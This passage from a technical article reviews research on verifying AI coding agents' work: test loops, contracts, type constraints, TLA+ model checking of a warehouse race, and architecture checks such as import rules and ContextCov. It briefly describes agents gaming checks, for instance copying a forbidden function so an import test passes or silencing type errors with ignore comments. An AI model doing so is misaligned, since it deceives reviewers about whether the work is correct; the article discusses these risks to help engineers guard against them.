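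The experiment is good evidence that test-first instructions don't prevent regressions in a small model. It is much weaker evidence of how much harm they do or how much the map helps, especially because Alonso and colleagues did no significance tests. They also tried the map with a different small model on 25 issues. The model solved eight with the map and six without it, and caused no regressions in either case.

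Other trials of test-first instructions are smaller still. The survey by Liang and colleagues cites SWE-Skills-Bench, which tested two test-first skills with Claude Code. One raised the pass rate from 21.4% to 28.6%, a gain of one task out of 14, and the other lowered it from 80% to 70%, a loss of one task out of ten.

### Running acceptance tests in a loop

In *From Runnable Code to Shippable Applications*, Liang, Wan and colleagues (2026) achieved much larger gains by letting agents run the tests and act on the results. Their agents built 20 web applications from short descriptions. Each test listed steps to take in a browser and the expected outcome, such as posting a product and then seeing it on the homepage. A language model carried out the steps and reported what went wrong, and the coding agent then made repairs.

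The loop took three forms. In one, the agent built a single feature at a time, and the system retested all the earlier features after each change. In another, the agent built the whole application and then repaired all the failures together. In the third, the agent decided when to test and when to stop. The baseline agent received the same tests as text but had no tools for running them and got only one attempt. The table gives the percentage of tests the finished applications passed, with partial passes counting as half.

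| Coding model | Tester | No loop | Feature by feature | Whole application | Agent decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M3 | MiniMax M3 | 65.1 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 87.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.8 | 84.6 | 83.2 | 91.5 |
| Qwen3.5 | Qwen3.5 | 75.0 | 79.8 | 70.6 | 74.2 |
| Qwen3.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0 | 84.4 | 81.8 | 84.4 |

MiniMax M3 and Sonnet 4.6 improved under every form of the loop. Qwen3.5 made only a small, non-significant gain when it worked feature by feature, and it did slightly worse than the baseline in the other two forms. The main problem was its testing. It often gave the browser an invalid command and then reported the application as faulty when nothing happened. In one case the same mistake used up all five rounds of repair. Qwen3.5 marked 56.2% of test runs as failures, compared with 21.3% when Sonnet tested applications that Qwen3.5 had written.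 The coding agent therefore spent its effort repairing features that already worked, and the system gave up on 48.8% of features, compared with 12.1% when Sonnet did the testing.

Replacing only the tester turned the losses into gains of 6.8 to 9.4 points, though only the largest improvement, in the form where the agent decides, was significant at the 5% level. These tests are not machine-checkable by the definition used here, because a language model decides whether each one passes. Comparing two numbers removes the risk of misreading the result, although the expected answer can still be wrong.

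The gains show the value of repair more than the value of writing tests first, because the baseline agent had also read the tests. In these experiments, the loop used the same human-written benchmark tests that determined the final score. The agents therefore got better at passing tests they could see, and the study doesn't measure how the applications behaved in cases those tests didn't cover. That improvement is still useful to a team whose acceptance tests describe most of what it wants.

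The loop uses many tokens. With Sonnet, repairing the whole application at once used 1.5 million extra tokens per application, and the other two forms of repair used about 4 million each. Whole-application repair took the fewest tokens to gain accuracy, but it often damaged features that had worked. With MiniMax M3, accuracy fell between consecutive rounds at least once in 14 of the 20 applications. Liang and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the best version so far instead of the last one.

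### Working out the contract before the tests

People supplied the tests in the web application experiments. An agent that has to write its own tests needs a way to decide what to test. In *Grounding AI Agents in Contracts*, Tufano, McClure and colleagues (2026) tried making the agent write out the contract first.

The experiment used 90 past bugs from Google's production systems. For each one, an agent running Gemini 3 Flash received the repaired source file, but not its existing tests or any information about the bug. One version of the agent wrote tests directly. The other first wrote a contract for each function in ordinary language, with a list of tests that would check it. A set of tests counted as detecting the bug if it passed on the repaired code and failed on the old code.

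Over five runs, the agent that wrote contracts detected 63.2% of the bugs and the other agent 53.4%, a difference of 9.8 points. After a single run, the difference was 4.2 points (41.1% versus 36.9%) and was not statistically significant. Contracts increased token use by 38%, but the increase seems reasonable. On average, three runs with contracts detected 56.6% of the bugs, slightly more than five runs without them, and used about 17% fewer tokens.

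Contracts helped most when they covered the behaviour that the bug had violated, as judged by a language model. The agent's tests detected the bug in 54.9% of runs with such a contract, compared with 19.4% of runs where the contract didn't cover that behaviour. Some of that gap may exist because certain bugs are easier both to describe and to detect. Nearly half of the runs with a relevant contract still missed the bug, most often because the inputs were too simple to trigger it or because the agent had written down scenarios but never tested them.

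These results apply only partly to test-driven development, because the agent inferred each contract from code that was already correct. An agent writing tests before the code exists would have only the request to work from. If the agent in the experiment had read the buggy version, it might have recorded the bug as intended behaviour. Tufano and colleagues suggest that comments, callers and existing tests can reveal what the developers meant, but their experiment doesn't test whether an agent can infer those intentions from faulty code.

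### Whether models follow the tests they read

A model given tests in its prompt can write code that passes them without relying much on them. It may simply reproduce the usual solution to a familiar problem. *Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to detect this by changing only the tests' expected answers.

One of their tasks is to remove duplicates from a list. The description doesn't specify the order of the result, so two rules are equally valid. Two otherwise identical prompts give different expected outputs for the input `[3, 1, 3, 2]`. One gives `[3, 1, 2]`, which keeps the original order, and the other gives `[1, 2, 3]`, which sorts the numbers. The model writes a program for each prompt, and the researchers run both programs on new inputs. The model succeeds only if each program follows the rule shown by the examples in its prompt.

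The researchers wrote 20 such pairs of rules, made six versions of each with different inputs, and ran five open-weight models three times on all 120 versions. The average success rates were 11.1% for two models, 24.2% for a third, 60.6% for Qwen3.6-27B, and 65.8% for Qwen3.8-27B. The two Qwen models followed both rules every time when the prompt stated them in words, so they could write either program but often failed to infer the rule from the examples.

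Models tended to fall back on the more conventional rule. Qwen3.8-27B followed the first rule of each pair, usually its default, in 95.6% of cases where the tests called for it, but followed the second in only 70.3% of cases where the tests called for that one. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, one of the weaker models, followed the first rule in 65% of cases where the tests showed the second.

Adding correct answers to the example inputs raised accuracy by 3.5 to 7.5 points for all five models on MBPP+, a benchmark of short Python tasks, but showed no clear benefit on LiveCodeBench, a set of harder programming problems.

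In these experiments the models wrote each program once and never ran the tests. An agent that ran them would see a sorted list where the test expected the original order, and could correct the program. The results are therefore a reason to run the tests, not just show them to the model, and to state any unusual rule in words too. For `reserve`, that means keeping the sentence "refuse and leave the stock unchanged" beside the test that expects `(10, False)`, because a model might otherwise follow the common practice of sending whatever is available.

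### What might reconcile the results

In their survey, Liang and colleagues do not average results like these, because the experiments use tests for different purposes and measure different things. They propose a study that keeps the model, tasks and budget fixed and varies four things separately: whether the model sees tests beforehand, whether it must observe a failure, whether it gets results back, and whether it has to refactor. Until someone runs such a study, the most likely explanations for the mixed results seem to be the strength of the model, the choice of tests and the source of the expected answers.

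The harm from test-first instructions appeared in a small, compressed model, and Alonso and colleagues acknowledge that leading models may not show it. Such instructions do seem to have little effect on stronger models. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) changed the prompts of four models to encourage or discourage new test files. The number of issues solved on SWE-bench Verified changed by at most 13 out of 500, and none of the differences was significant, though the cost often changed a lot. GPT-5.2 created test files for only 2.4% of the issues and solved 71.8%, while Claude Opus 4.5 created them for 83.6% and solved 74.4%.

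Strength alone doesn't fully explain the results, though. In the web application experiments, Qwen3.5 scored highest of the three models before testing but gained the least from its own loop. A model can be good at writing code and bad at judging it, so a team should check its tester on a few applications already known to be right or wrong. When Liang, Wan and colleagues did this with 40 checks, their tester caught every planted fault but also rejected a quarter of the correct cases.

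The choice of tests matters too. TDAD's map showed the agent which existing tests its change might break, and a new test for the bug would probably not cover the same behaviour. According to *SCATE* (2026), agents choosing what to test often favour simple methods and avoid complex logic, even when told to cover as much code as possible.

Tests that catch more faults are not necessarily better at guiding a model. In their work on whether models follow tests, Liang and colleagues also compared stronger and weaker sets of three tests for 180 tasks. The stronger sets caught 92.3% of a separate collection of faulty programs, and the weaker sets caught 62.0%. But when models read the tests before writing code, the choice of set changed their success rates by only −0.6 to +1.1 points, and the difference was not significant for any model. A team therefore has good reason to choose thorough tests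 for its gate, but shouldn't expect them to improve the agent's first draft.

The source of the expected answers may matter most. They came from people in the web application experiments and from repaired code in Google's. Both are more reliable than an agent's guess at what a request means. Mohsin and colleagues warn their agent never to "read the expected answer off what the current code returns", since a test made that way passes even when the code is wrong. Some systems generate several programs and use the answer most of them produce, but programs from the same model can reflect the same misunderstanding.

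The most direct remedy is to ask the person who made the request. In TiCoder, an interactive system that both the survey and the web application paper discuss, the model proposes test cases and asks the user to confirm or reject them before it writes the code. Five such questions raised the proportion of correct first attempts by 46 percentage points. The survey cautions that the larger evaluations used a correct program in place of a user, whereas real users are sometimes unsure what they want.

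## Defining the domain in types, schemas and state models

A test checks one case, but some decisions apply throughout a system. In the warehouse system, for instance, a quantity must be a positive whole number, and every function that handles quantities has to respect that. A domain model states such decisions once, by defining the things a system deals with, the states they can be in and the allowed steps between those states. A team can write its domain model as a prose glossary, but an agent may ignore that like any other instruction. Types, schemas and state models express the same definitions in forms that a program can check.

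### Types, schemas and allowed steps

In Python, a type for quantities could look like this:

```python
from dataclasses import dataclass

@dataclass(frozen=True)
class Quantity:
    units: int

    def __post_init__(self):
        if type(self.units) is not int or self.units < 1:
            raise ValueError("a quantity is a whole number above zero")

def reserve(stock: int, qty: Quantity) -> tuple[int, bool]:
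    ...
```

A type checker such as mypy finds values of the wrong type without running the code. It would reject `reserve(10, 3)`, because 3 is an ordinary integer, and accept `reserve(10, Quantity(3))`. It would also accept `Quantity(-3)`, but creating that value raises an error when the program runs, so `reserve` never receives it. Rust can catch more of these mistakes before the program runs. Its standard library type `NonZeroU32` holds whole numbers from 1 to about 4.3 billion. A program that tries to make one from −3 doesn't compile, and a program that makes one from an ordinary number must handle the case where that number is zero.

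With `Quantity` in place, a few tests of the type itself replace the tests of how `reserve` handles 0, −3 or 2.5, and the same tests for the functions that ship, release and return goods. The team still needs the three example tests of `reserve`, because 3, 10 and 12 are all valid quantities and the type doesn't compare them with the stock. Python programmers can silence a mypy error with the comment `# type: ignore`, so a gate based on mypy should reject new comments of that kind.

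A type checker sees only the program, whereas an order from a website arrives as text while the program is running. A schema describes what such data must look like. This one is in the JSON Schema format:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "product": {"type": "string"},
    "qty": {"type": "integer", "minimum": 1}
  },
  "required": ["product", "qty"],
  "additionalProperties": false
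}
```

A validator that applies this schema rejects an order for −3 cups, or one with no quantity, before any warehouse code runs. The program then converts the number to a `Quantity`, and the type keeps invalid quantities out of the code that follows. Libraries such as Pydantic can generate the schema from the type, which keeps the two definitions consistent.

Other rules concern the order of events. Suppose a reservation starts out as held, and the warehouse later either ships the goods or releases them for someone else. A state machine lists the allowed steps:

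```python
NEXT = {
    "held": {"shipped", "released"},
    "shipped": set(),
    "released": set(),
}
```

If every change of status goes through one function that checks this table, the program will reject any attempt to ship goods it has already released. To add a "returned" status, an agent has to change the table, where a reviewer can easily see the change.

### Applying type rules while the model writes

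Type checkers normally run on finished code, but *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He et al., 2025) describes a system that applies type rules while the model is writing. After each token, the system checks whether the unfinished program could still become one that passes the type checker. If it couldn't, the system discards the token and draws another. For example, suppose `num` holds a number and the model has written `parseInt(num`. Because `parseInt` expects text, the system rejects `, 10)` but allows `.toString()`, which converts the number to text.

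The researchers tested six open-weight models on short functions in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types. When the models wrote functions from scratch, the constraints removed 74.8% of compilation errors on the HumanEval benchmark and 56.0% on the MBPP benchmark. Preventing every syntax error would have removed only 9.0% and 4.8% of them. The number of programs that passed their tests rose by an average of only 3.5%.

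Even that gain depends on a favourable set-up. The system covers only part of TypeScript, so Mündler and colleagues kept every program that compiled without the constraints and applied them only to the failures. The constraints therefore could not break a program that already compiled.

Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, applied the same constraints to every program from the start, and the benefit disappeared. The same six models wrote correct programs more often without the constraints in all but two comparisons, where the difference was not significant. Qwen2.5-32B, the strongest of the six, solved 82.3% of HumanEval tasks without the constraints and 72.3% with them.

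The cause was valid code that the system didn't support. In one task, the unconstrained model called a helper function, `isPalindrome`, and defined it further down. TypeScript permits this, but the constraint system does not. When constrained, the model wrote `is`, the system blocked the rest of the name, and the model ended up with `isNaN`, a built-in function that does something else. The program compiled but gave wrong answers. In other cases, the model repeated itself until it ran out of time.

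Biagiola and colleagues switched to TOML, a simple configuration file format, to test complete constraints, because they could enforce its whole grammar. The smallest model's exact matches rose from 31.3% to 48.1%, while the largest model's stayed at 62.5% because it hardly ever made syntax errors. When they then forbade the optional space before each equals sign, the largest model's exact matches fell to 1.9%. Teams that constrain generation should therefore check that their rules accept the code the model normally writes, including harmless layout differences.

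*Generative Compilation* (Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by using the real Rust compiler. A small program closes any open brackets in the unfinished code and fills the gaps with placeholders that fit any type, so that the compiler can check it. If the compiler finds an error, the system stops the model, shows it the message and lets it try again. This also works with commercial models, whose token probabilities are not public.

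Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues tested seven models on translating C libraries into Rust and on using library functions that had recently changed. Both tasks often produce compiler errors. The table gives unweighted averages over the 14 combinations of model and task.

| Compiler feedback | Programs that failed to compile | Programs that passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.9% | 26.4% |
| After each complete attempt | 20.7% | 59.5% |
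| During generation as well | 13.1% | 63.0% |

Most of the benefit comes from running the compiler at all, which any coding agent can already do. Early feedback adds a little accuracy and saves time because the model doesn't keep building on a mistake. In the median case, the error message came three lines after the faulty code, compared with 89 lines when the compiler ran only on the complete file. An earlier system, *TreeCoder* (2025), also used existing Rust tools during generation and raised the share of programs that compiled from 63.8% to 88.3%.

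These experiments support domain types only indirectly. They enforce the general rules of TypeScript, Rust and TOML, and none compares a model's work with and without a glossary, a business schema or a type like `Quantity`. A compiler enforces `Quantity` like any other type, so the agent should get equally useful error messages. But someone has to choose the types first, and these studies don't measure how much a good choice helps.

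### Checking two requests at once

`Quantity` deals with one value at a time, and the table of allowed steps deals with one reservation at a time. Some faults appear only when two requests are handled at once. Suppose the warehouse keeps its stock in a shared database, and the code around `reserve` checks whether there is enough stock, then subtracts the goods in a separate operation. There are five units in stock, and two requests for three units each arrive at the same moment.

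Model checking is a way to examine every order in which the operations could happen. It needs a description of the possible states, the steps from one state to the next, and an invariant to check. TLA+ is a language for writing such descriptions:

```
---- MODULE Warehouse ----
EXTENDS Integers
VARIABLES stock, at

Init == /\ stock = 5
        /\ at = [r \in {"A", "B"} |-> "check"]

Check(r) == /\ at[r] = "check"
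            /\ at' = [at EXCEPT ![r] =
                 IF stock >= 3 THEN "subtract" ELSE "refused"]
            /\ stock' = stock

Subtract(r) == /\ at[r] = "subtract"
               /\ stock' = stock - 3
               /\ at' = [at EXCEPT ![r] = "reserved"]

Next == \E r \in {"A", "B"} : Check(r) \/ Subtract(r)

NeverNegative == stock >= 0
====
```

The variable `at` records how far each request has got. The symbol `/\` means "and", `\/` means "or", and `\E` means "there is some". A prime mark refers to a variable's value in the next state, so `stock' = stock - 3` means that the step reduces the stock by three. `Init` describes the starting state, and `Next` allows either request to take its next step at any time.

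The usual checker for TLA+ is TLC, which examines every reachable state in a finite version of a specification, as *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) explains. TLC begins with the starting state, works out every possible next state and checks the invariant in each. It repeats this from each new state until it finds a violation or runs out of new states. By default, it also reports any state with no next step as a deadlock. In this model, such a state only means that both requests have finished, so the team would switch that check off.

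The requests can run in six different orders, four of which break the invariant. TLC would stop at the first violation and print the path to it:

| State | Step taken | Stock | Request A | Request B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start | 5 | check | check |
| 2 | A checks | 5 | subtract | check |
| 3 | B checks | 5 | subtract | subtract |
| 4 | A subtracts | 2 | reserved | subtract |
| 5 | B subtracts | −1 | reserved | reserved |

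Each request did what its code told it to do, and the three example tests of `reserve` would still pass. The fault is that B could check the stock before A had subtracted from it. The repair is to make checking and subtracting a single step:

```
Reserve(r) ==
  /\ at[r] = "check"
  /\ IF stock >= 3
     THEN /\ stock' = stock - 3
          /\ at' = [at EXCEPT ![r] = "reserved"]
     ELSE /\ stock' = stock
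          /\ at' = [at EXCEPT ![r] = "refused"]
```

With `Reserve(r)` as the only step in `Next`, TLC finds just five reachable states. Whichever request comes second sees a stock of two and gets a refusal. In the real system, one database command can do the same job:

```sql
UPDATE products SET stock = stock - 3
WHERE name = 'cup' AND stock >= 3
```

If the command changes a row, the program confirms the reservation, and if it changes none, the program refuses.

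The search can miss a bug if the invariant is too weak. Suppose two requests, each for three cups, both read a stock of five. Each calculates the new stock itself and writes back 2, instead of subtracting from the shared figure. The stock never becomes negative, so an invariant that only forbids negative stock would hold, even though the warehouse has promised six cups and owns five. A better invariant would require the remaining stock plus the reserved units to equal five in every state.

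A search like this can cover far more orderings of steps than anyone could test. If ten requests each check the stock and then subtract from it, and there is enough for all of them, the steps can happen in 20!/2^10 orders, or about 2.4 quadrillion. But each request is in one of three positions (about to check, about to subtract, or finished), so TLC has only 3^10 = 59,049 states to examine. The number still triples with every extra request, so people check small versions of a design, and a clean result for two requests doesn't establish that the design works for a hundred.

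### Bugs that agents have found this way

Writing a formal model used to take an expert, and many teams never tried. In September 2026, Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, posted that he had used the AI model Opus 5.5 to describe the Claude Agent SDK, a library for building agents, formally in Lean and sometimes in TLA+. A couple of short prompts led to 16 pull requests that fixed bugs and race conditions (faults that depend on the order of events, like the one in the warehouse).

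In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) accept that the bugs were real and consider the method very effective for finding them, but warn that such a run doesn't show the rest of the code to be correct. Both work for Runtime Verification, a company that specialises in this kind of analysis. The case also has no comparison, and Opus 5.5 might have found some of the same bugs by simply reading the code, so we can't tell from the 16 fixes how much the formal descriptions added. The method has already been copied in *agent-formal-verify*, a third-party skill for Pi and other coding agents, which has the agent model selected parts of the code, trace each violation back to lines of source and try to reproduce the bug.

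The evidence is stronger for model checking that works on the code itself. A bounded model checker considers every run up to a chosen number of loop repetitions and uses a logic solver to search for one that breaks a rule. Its weakness is that functions often depend on conditions nobody wrote down. In *Agentic Model Checking* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an agent supplies those conditions and the checker tests them.

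One example is a function that reads four bytes from memory without checking that four are available. The agent first proposes the precondition that the memory address isn't null. The checker finds a valid address with fewer than four readable bytes after it, so the agent tightens the precondition to require four readable bytes. A tighter precondition could hide a real bug by ruling out the inputs that trigger it, so the system accepts the change only if the solver finds that none of the function's known callers would violate the new precondition.

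On 29 Linux driver tasks with known faults, the checker CBMC found 10 by itself and 18 with the agent's help. On 27 smaller tasks, which CBMC could mostly handle alone, the agent made no difference. Sun and colleagues also used an operating system written largely by AI to compare their system with FM-Agent, which relies on a language model's reasoning instead of a solver. Of their system's 43 reports, 21 were real bugs, compared with 20 of FM-Agent's 120. By 23 November 2026, Linux maintainers had merged 14 fixes based on the system's findings.

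The system mostly found violations of general rules, such as reading past the end of a block of memory. FM-Agent found six cases where a function broke its documented interface or did things in the wrong order, and the solver-based system found none. Selling the same cup twice breaks no general rule of programming, so a team that wants to prevent it still has to write the invariant.

### Connecting the model to the code

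The repaired TLA+ model is correct even if the program still has the bug. Wayne (2026), in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, supports using TLA+ but cautions that a correct design doesn't automatically become correct code. The model and the code can also differ when an agent writes the model from existing code, because it may leave out an error path or merge two steps into one. If an agent modeled the warehouse's check and subtraction as a single step, TLC would find no error, but the program's stock could still reach −1.

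*SysMoBench* (2025) scores TLA+ models that AI systems write for real software, and notes that these AI systems sometimes imitate well-known examples from their training data. Tolmach and Klaus describe a case involving etcd, a database that uses the Raft protocol to keep copies on several servers in agreement. Claude's model of etcd passed every check, but it was essentially the specification from the original Raft paper and had little to do with etcd. Specifications from leading AI models scored close to 100% for syntax and about 46% for agreement with the code.

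Trace checking uses records of real runs to test whether the program agrees with the model. The program logs each step and the values involved, and a tool checks whether the model allows that sequence. Suppose a warehouse log shows the program accepting both requests with the stock at five. The check fails because in the repaired model the stock is always two when the second request is handled. The method can detect only mismatches that occur in the recorded runs, so it may miss those that depend on a rare order of events. Antithesis' *Verifying formal models of Raft implementations* (2026) introduces the technique alongside its AI-assisted models of the Raft libraries from etcd and HashiCorp.

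A team can also work in the other direction and turn paths through the model into tests. The five-state path above gives the exact order of steps for a test to force. Eisele (2026), in *Formal Verification for AI-Generated Java*, had a coding agent build such a test for two callers that both try to take the last item in stock. The test holds each caller after its check until the other has checked too, then lets both subtract. The stock reaches −1 every time, so nobody has to run the program thousands of times to hit the bad timing by chance. The same sequence can serve as a regression test for the repaired code.

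For code that turns an input into an output, Tolmach and Klaus suggest running the model and the program on the same generated inputs and comparing the results. This catches some translation mistakes with little effort but doesn't prove that the two are equivalent. They would prefer to have a conventional tool translate the code into the model by fixed rules, because correcting a mistake in a rule fixes every translation that uses it, whereas correcting an AI-written model fixes only that model.

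Fixed translation keeps all the detail of the code, which can be too much for a protocol that involves many machines. For such protocols, Tolmach and Klaus consider a simpler, hand-written model reasonable, as long as someone also shows that it covers all the relevant behavior of the code. They think automatic formalization tends to skip that step.

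## Enforcing architecture rules

The repaired database command protects the stock only if every part of the program uses it. Suppose an agent working on the checkout page writes a separate command there that subtracts the goods without checking the stock first. The tests of `reserve` still pass and the state model is still correct, but two customers can again buy the same cup. To prevent this, the warehouse team adopts a rule about the code's structure: only the inventory module may write to the stock table (`products` in the command above).

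Rules like this are part of a program's architecture, which is how the code is divided into parts and how those parts may use one another. Agents can damage an architecture without breaking anything visible. In Sharma's example, an agent puts a new utility function next to the code that needs it, although the project keeps such functions in a shared foundation layer.

### From import statements to an error message

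Code files usually import what they need from other files, so a tool can work out much of a program's structure from its import statements. Suppose the warehouse program has three folders, `inventory`, `orders` and `reports`. In `inventory`, `stock_table.py` contains every command that changes the stock, and `api.py` contains the functions that other modules may call. The team can then express its rule as a dependency rule that no file outside `inventory` may import `inventory.stock_table`.

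To check the rule, a program parses each file, lists its imports and matches each one to a file in the project or to an outside library. The result is a graph with an arrow from every module to each module it imports. A dependency rule forbids certain arrows, so the checker only has to look for them. For a single rule, a short Python test will do:

```python
import ast
from pathlib import Path

PRIVATE = "inventory.stock_table"

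def imports(path):
    for node in ast.walk(ast.parse(path.read_text())):
        if isinstance(node, ast.Import):
            for item in node.names:
                yield node.lineno, item.name
        elif isinstance(node, ast.ImportFrom) and node.module:
            for item in node.names:
                yield node.lineno, f"{node.module}.{item.name}"

def test_only_inventory_writes_stock():
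    errors = []
    for path in Path(".").rglob("*.py"):
        if path.parts[0] == "inventory":
            continue
        for line, name in imports(path):
            if (name + ".").startswith(PRIVATE + "."):
                errors.append(
                    f"{path}:{line} imports {name}. Only inventory may "
                    "write to the stock table. Use inventory.api instead.")
    assert not errors, "\n".join(errors)
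```

If an agent imports the `save` function into the checkout page, the test fails with this message:

```
orders/checkout.py:14 imports inventory.stock_table.save. Only inventory
may write to the stock table. Use inventory.api instead.
```

The wording of this message matters because the agent will read it. An agent told only that the import is forbidden might copy `save` into the orders folder, which would pass the test without fixing the fault. The last sentence of the message points the agent to the right repair.

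This test is a small fitness function. Java teams often write theirs with a library called ArchUnit, which builds the graph for them.

The graph also reveals cycles. The orders module imports inventory to reserve goods. If an agent makes inventory import orders, perhaps to look up a delivery date, neither module can work without the other, and both become harder to test or replace. To find cycles, a checker can repeatedly remove any module that imports nothing still in the graph. If modules remain when it can remove no more, there is a cycle among them.

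Some rules forbid indirect imports as well as direct ones. Forbidding indirect imports would be a mistake here, because `orders` legitimately imports `inventory.api`, which imports `inventory.stock_table`. A team therefore has to decide whether each rule covers only direct imports or indirect ones too.

*ArchGuard-APR* (Feiz Deilami, 2026) describes a prototype that labels imports as unresolved or ambiguous when it can't match them to a file, because ignoring them would hide real dependencies and guessing their targets could produce false alarms. The prototype can also reject a whole report if some modules belong to no declared part of the system. Otherwise, an agent could create a `promotions` folder that no rule covers, and code in that folder could import anything.

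### What an import graph leaves out

The team's real rule is about writing to a database table, and the import rule only approximates it. The table here shows several ways the orders module could use the stock database table, and whether the test would catch each one.

| What the orders module does | Result of the import check | A better check |
|---|---|---|
| Imports `save` from `inventory.stock_table` | Rejects it, correctly | None needed |
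| Sends its own `UPDATE products` command through the shared database library | Accepts it, because orders needs that library for its own tables | Database permissions |
| Calls a function in `inventory.api` that sets the stock to any number | Accepts it, because the import is allowed | A contract on that function, or its removal |
| Loads `inventory.stock_table` by a name that it assembles at run time | Accepts it, because there is no import statement | A ban on loading modules this way |
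| Imports `inventory.stock_table` only to read the stock | Rejects it, although reading is harmless | A separate file for the functions that read |

The second case is the most likely, since an agent can write an SQL command in one line. The database itself can prevent it if the two modules connect under different accounts:

```sql
REVOKE INSERT, UPDATE, DELETE ON products FROM orders_app;
```

Any attempt by the orders account to change the table then fails, however the code is organised. The import check is still useful because it reports the problem earlier and shows how to fix it.

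Checkers miss even some ordinary dependencies. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) cites a benchmark in which ten tools found an average of 77% of the dependencies in the test code. Checkers often miss generated code and links that a program sets up while running.

Some architecture rules can't be usefully approximated by checking imports. Under a rule in VS Code's context file, agents must not use another component's storage keys and should create a proper interface instead. Applying that rule requires knowing which component owns each key. A language model can make the judgment, but not reliably enough to block a change. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations* (2026), which covers 109 open-source projects, reports overall accuracy above 90% for the strongest models. These models did less well on decisions that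 depended on infrastructure, unstated intentions or the interaction of several modules, and those are the cases where a team most needs help beyond an import check.

### OpenAI's product without hand-written code

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how a team at OpenAI built a whole product around structural checks. The team started with an empty repository in late August 2025 and decided that no person would write any of the code. Five months later, Codex had written about a million lines, including the tests and internal tools, in roughly 1,500 pull requests. Three engineers directed the work at first, and the team later grew to seven. Hundreds of people inside OpenAI have used the product.

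Each business domain, such as app settings, has the same layers in a fixed order: types, config, repo, service, runtime and UI. Code may depend on other layers in only one direction along this order. Features that every domain needs, such as login and telemetry, enter through a single interface called Providers. Custom linters and structural tests, which Codex also wrote, reject any other dependency. Other linters limit file size and enforce naming and logging conventions. The team writes the error messages as instructions for the agent on how to fix the problem.

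Within those boundaries, the agent has a lot of freedom. For example, the team requires Codex to check the shape of incoming data where it enters the system, but doesn't prescribe a library.

Lopopolo says that companies usually put off such a strict architecture until they have hundreds of engineers, but that agents need it early because they copy whatever patterns they find, including bad ones. The engineers used to spend every Friday cleaning up after Codex, until they turned their preferences into mechanical rules and scheduled agents to look for deviations and open small repair requests. The code still drifted, but the rules made the drift easier to find and correct.

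The team also keeps few checks that block a merge. Lopopolo argues that when agents produce so much code, fixing mistakes takes little effort and waiting holds up a lot of work, but acknowledges that the same policy would be irresponsible in a team with lower output. This reasoning suits untidy code better than the stock table, where a mistake could lead to sales of goods that don't exist before anyone corrects it.

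The account shows that a team can build and run a large product this way, but not how much the layers contributed, because the team built no version without them and Lopopolo gives no figures for violations or defects. The claim that the work took about a tenth of the usual time is the team's own estimate. Böckeler (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, notes that OpenAI has an interest in persuading people that AI can maintain code, and that the account doesn't explain how the team verified the product's behaviour. Lopopolo says Codex operates the application to reproduce bugs and confirm repairs, but doesn't report how well this works. The team doesn't know whether the architecture will stay coherent over several years.

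Böckeler doubts that the approach will transfer easily to older programs. She compares the attempt to running a code analysis tool on a project that has never had one and "drowning in alerts".

### Compiling a context file into checks

OpenAI's engineers designed their rules and checks together. Most teams already have rules in a context file, which is where Sharma's ContextCov starts.

ContextCov first splits the file into separate rules and records the headings above each one. "Use pytest" under the headings "Backend" and "Testing" applies only to backend tests, so a language model rewrites the rule to include that limit. The model then sorts the rules into four kinds. For rules that a program can enforce, a coding agent writes a check in Python and tries it on the repository, and ContextCov accepts the check only if it is valid code that runs. Developers can read and edit the results before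 using them.

| Kind of rule | Example from VS Code's context file | How ContextCov applies it | Checks in the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands | Never use `npm run compile` | A wrapper blocks the command | 296 |
| Source code | Prefer `async` and `await` to `then` calls | A search of the parsed code reports the line | 241 |
| Structure | The `workbench` folder has a fixed set of subfolders | A program checks file locations and the import graph | 158 |
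| Design principles | Don't use another component's storage keys | A language model gives a warning | 93 |

A rule translated into an automated check can be stricter than its author intended. ContextCov interprets ambiguous rules strictly, so "Use pnpm" blocks three other package managers throughout the project. Sharma argues that developers can correct a false alarm but won't notice a missed violation. The checks reported 5,435 violations in the existing code of 12 projects, and 82.8% of the 384 that people examined were real. Nobody measured how many violations the checks missed.

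#### The trial on 300 tasks

The 12 projects were those in SWE-bench Lite, whose issues predate context files. Sharma therefore had a language model write a context file for each project from its contributor guides, linter settings and build scripts. An agent running GPT-5.2 then attempted the 300 tasks under three conditions: with the file alone, with comments from a critic (Claude Opus 4.5), and with ContextCov's checks.

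| | Context file alone | Language-model critic | ContextCov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches without violations | 67.0% | 50.3% | 88.3% |
| Issues solved | 53.0% | 52.3% | 57.3% |
| Average rounds of feedback | None | 2.85 | 1.67 |
| Average time to produce the feedback | None | 134 seconds | 28 seconds |
| Average total time per task | 328 seconds | 461 seconds | 422 seconds |

The first row somewhat favours ContextCov because ContextCov's own checks produced the scores. The critic's figure in that row also needs extra caution. Sharma reports the same result for the critic's patches, 151 clean patches and an average of 1.01 violations, whether ContextCov's checks or the critic itself scores them. Two such different scoring methods are unlikely to give identical results, so one set of numbers may be a copying error.

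The improvement amounts to 13 more solved issues, with the largest gains in Django and the mathematics library SymPy. It is statistically significant at the 5% level (p = 0.031), but would not be after a standard correction for Sharma's three comparisons. The agents with feedback also had up to five rounds to revise their work, while the agent with only the context file had none. The critic's agent had those rounds too and gained nothing, so extra attempts alone don't guarantee an improvement, though poor comments from the critic may have cancelled out the benefit of the extra rounds.

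At the end of the trial, 35 of ContextCov's patches still broke source-code rules, but none broke a rule about commands or architecture. Sharma doesn't give the same breakdown for the other two groups. The trial is therefore evidence for executable feedback in general, but it doesn't show how often the agents would have broken a dependency rule without that feedback.

Patches that followed the rules were only slightly more likely to solve the issue. When the agent had only the context file, 55% of its patches without violations solved the issue, compared with 49% of those with violations.

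### Rules that the code already breaks

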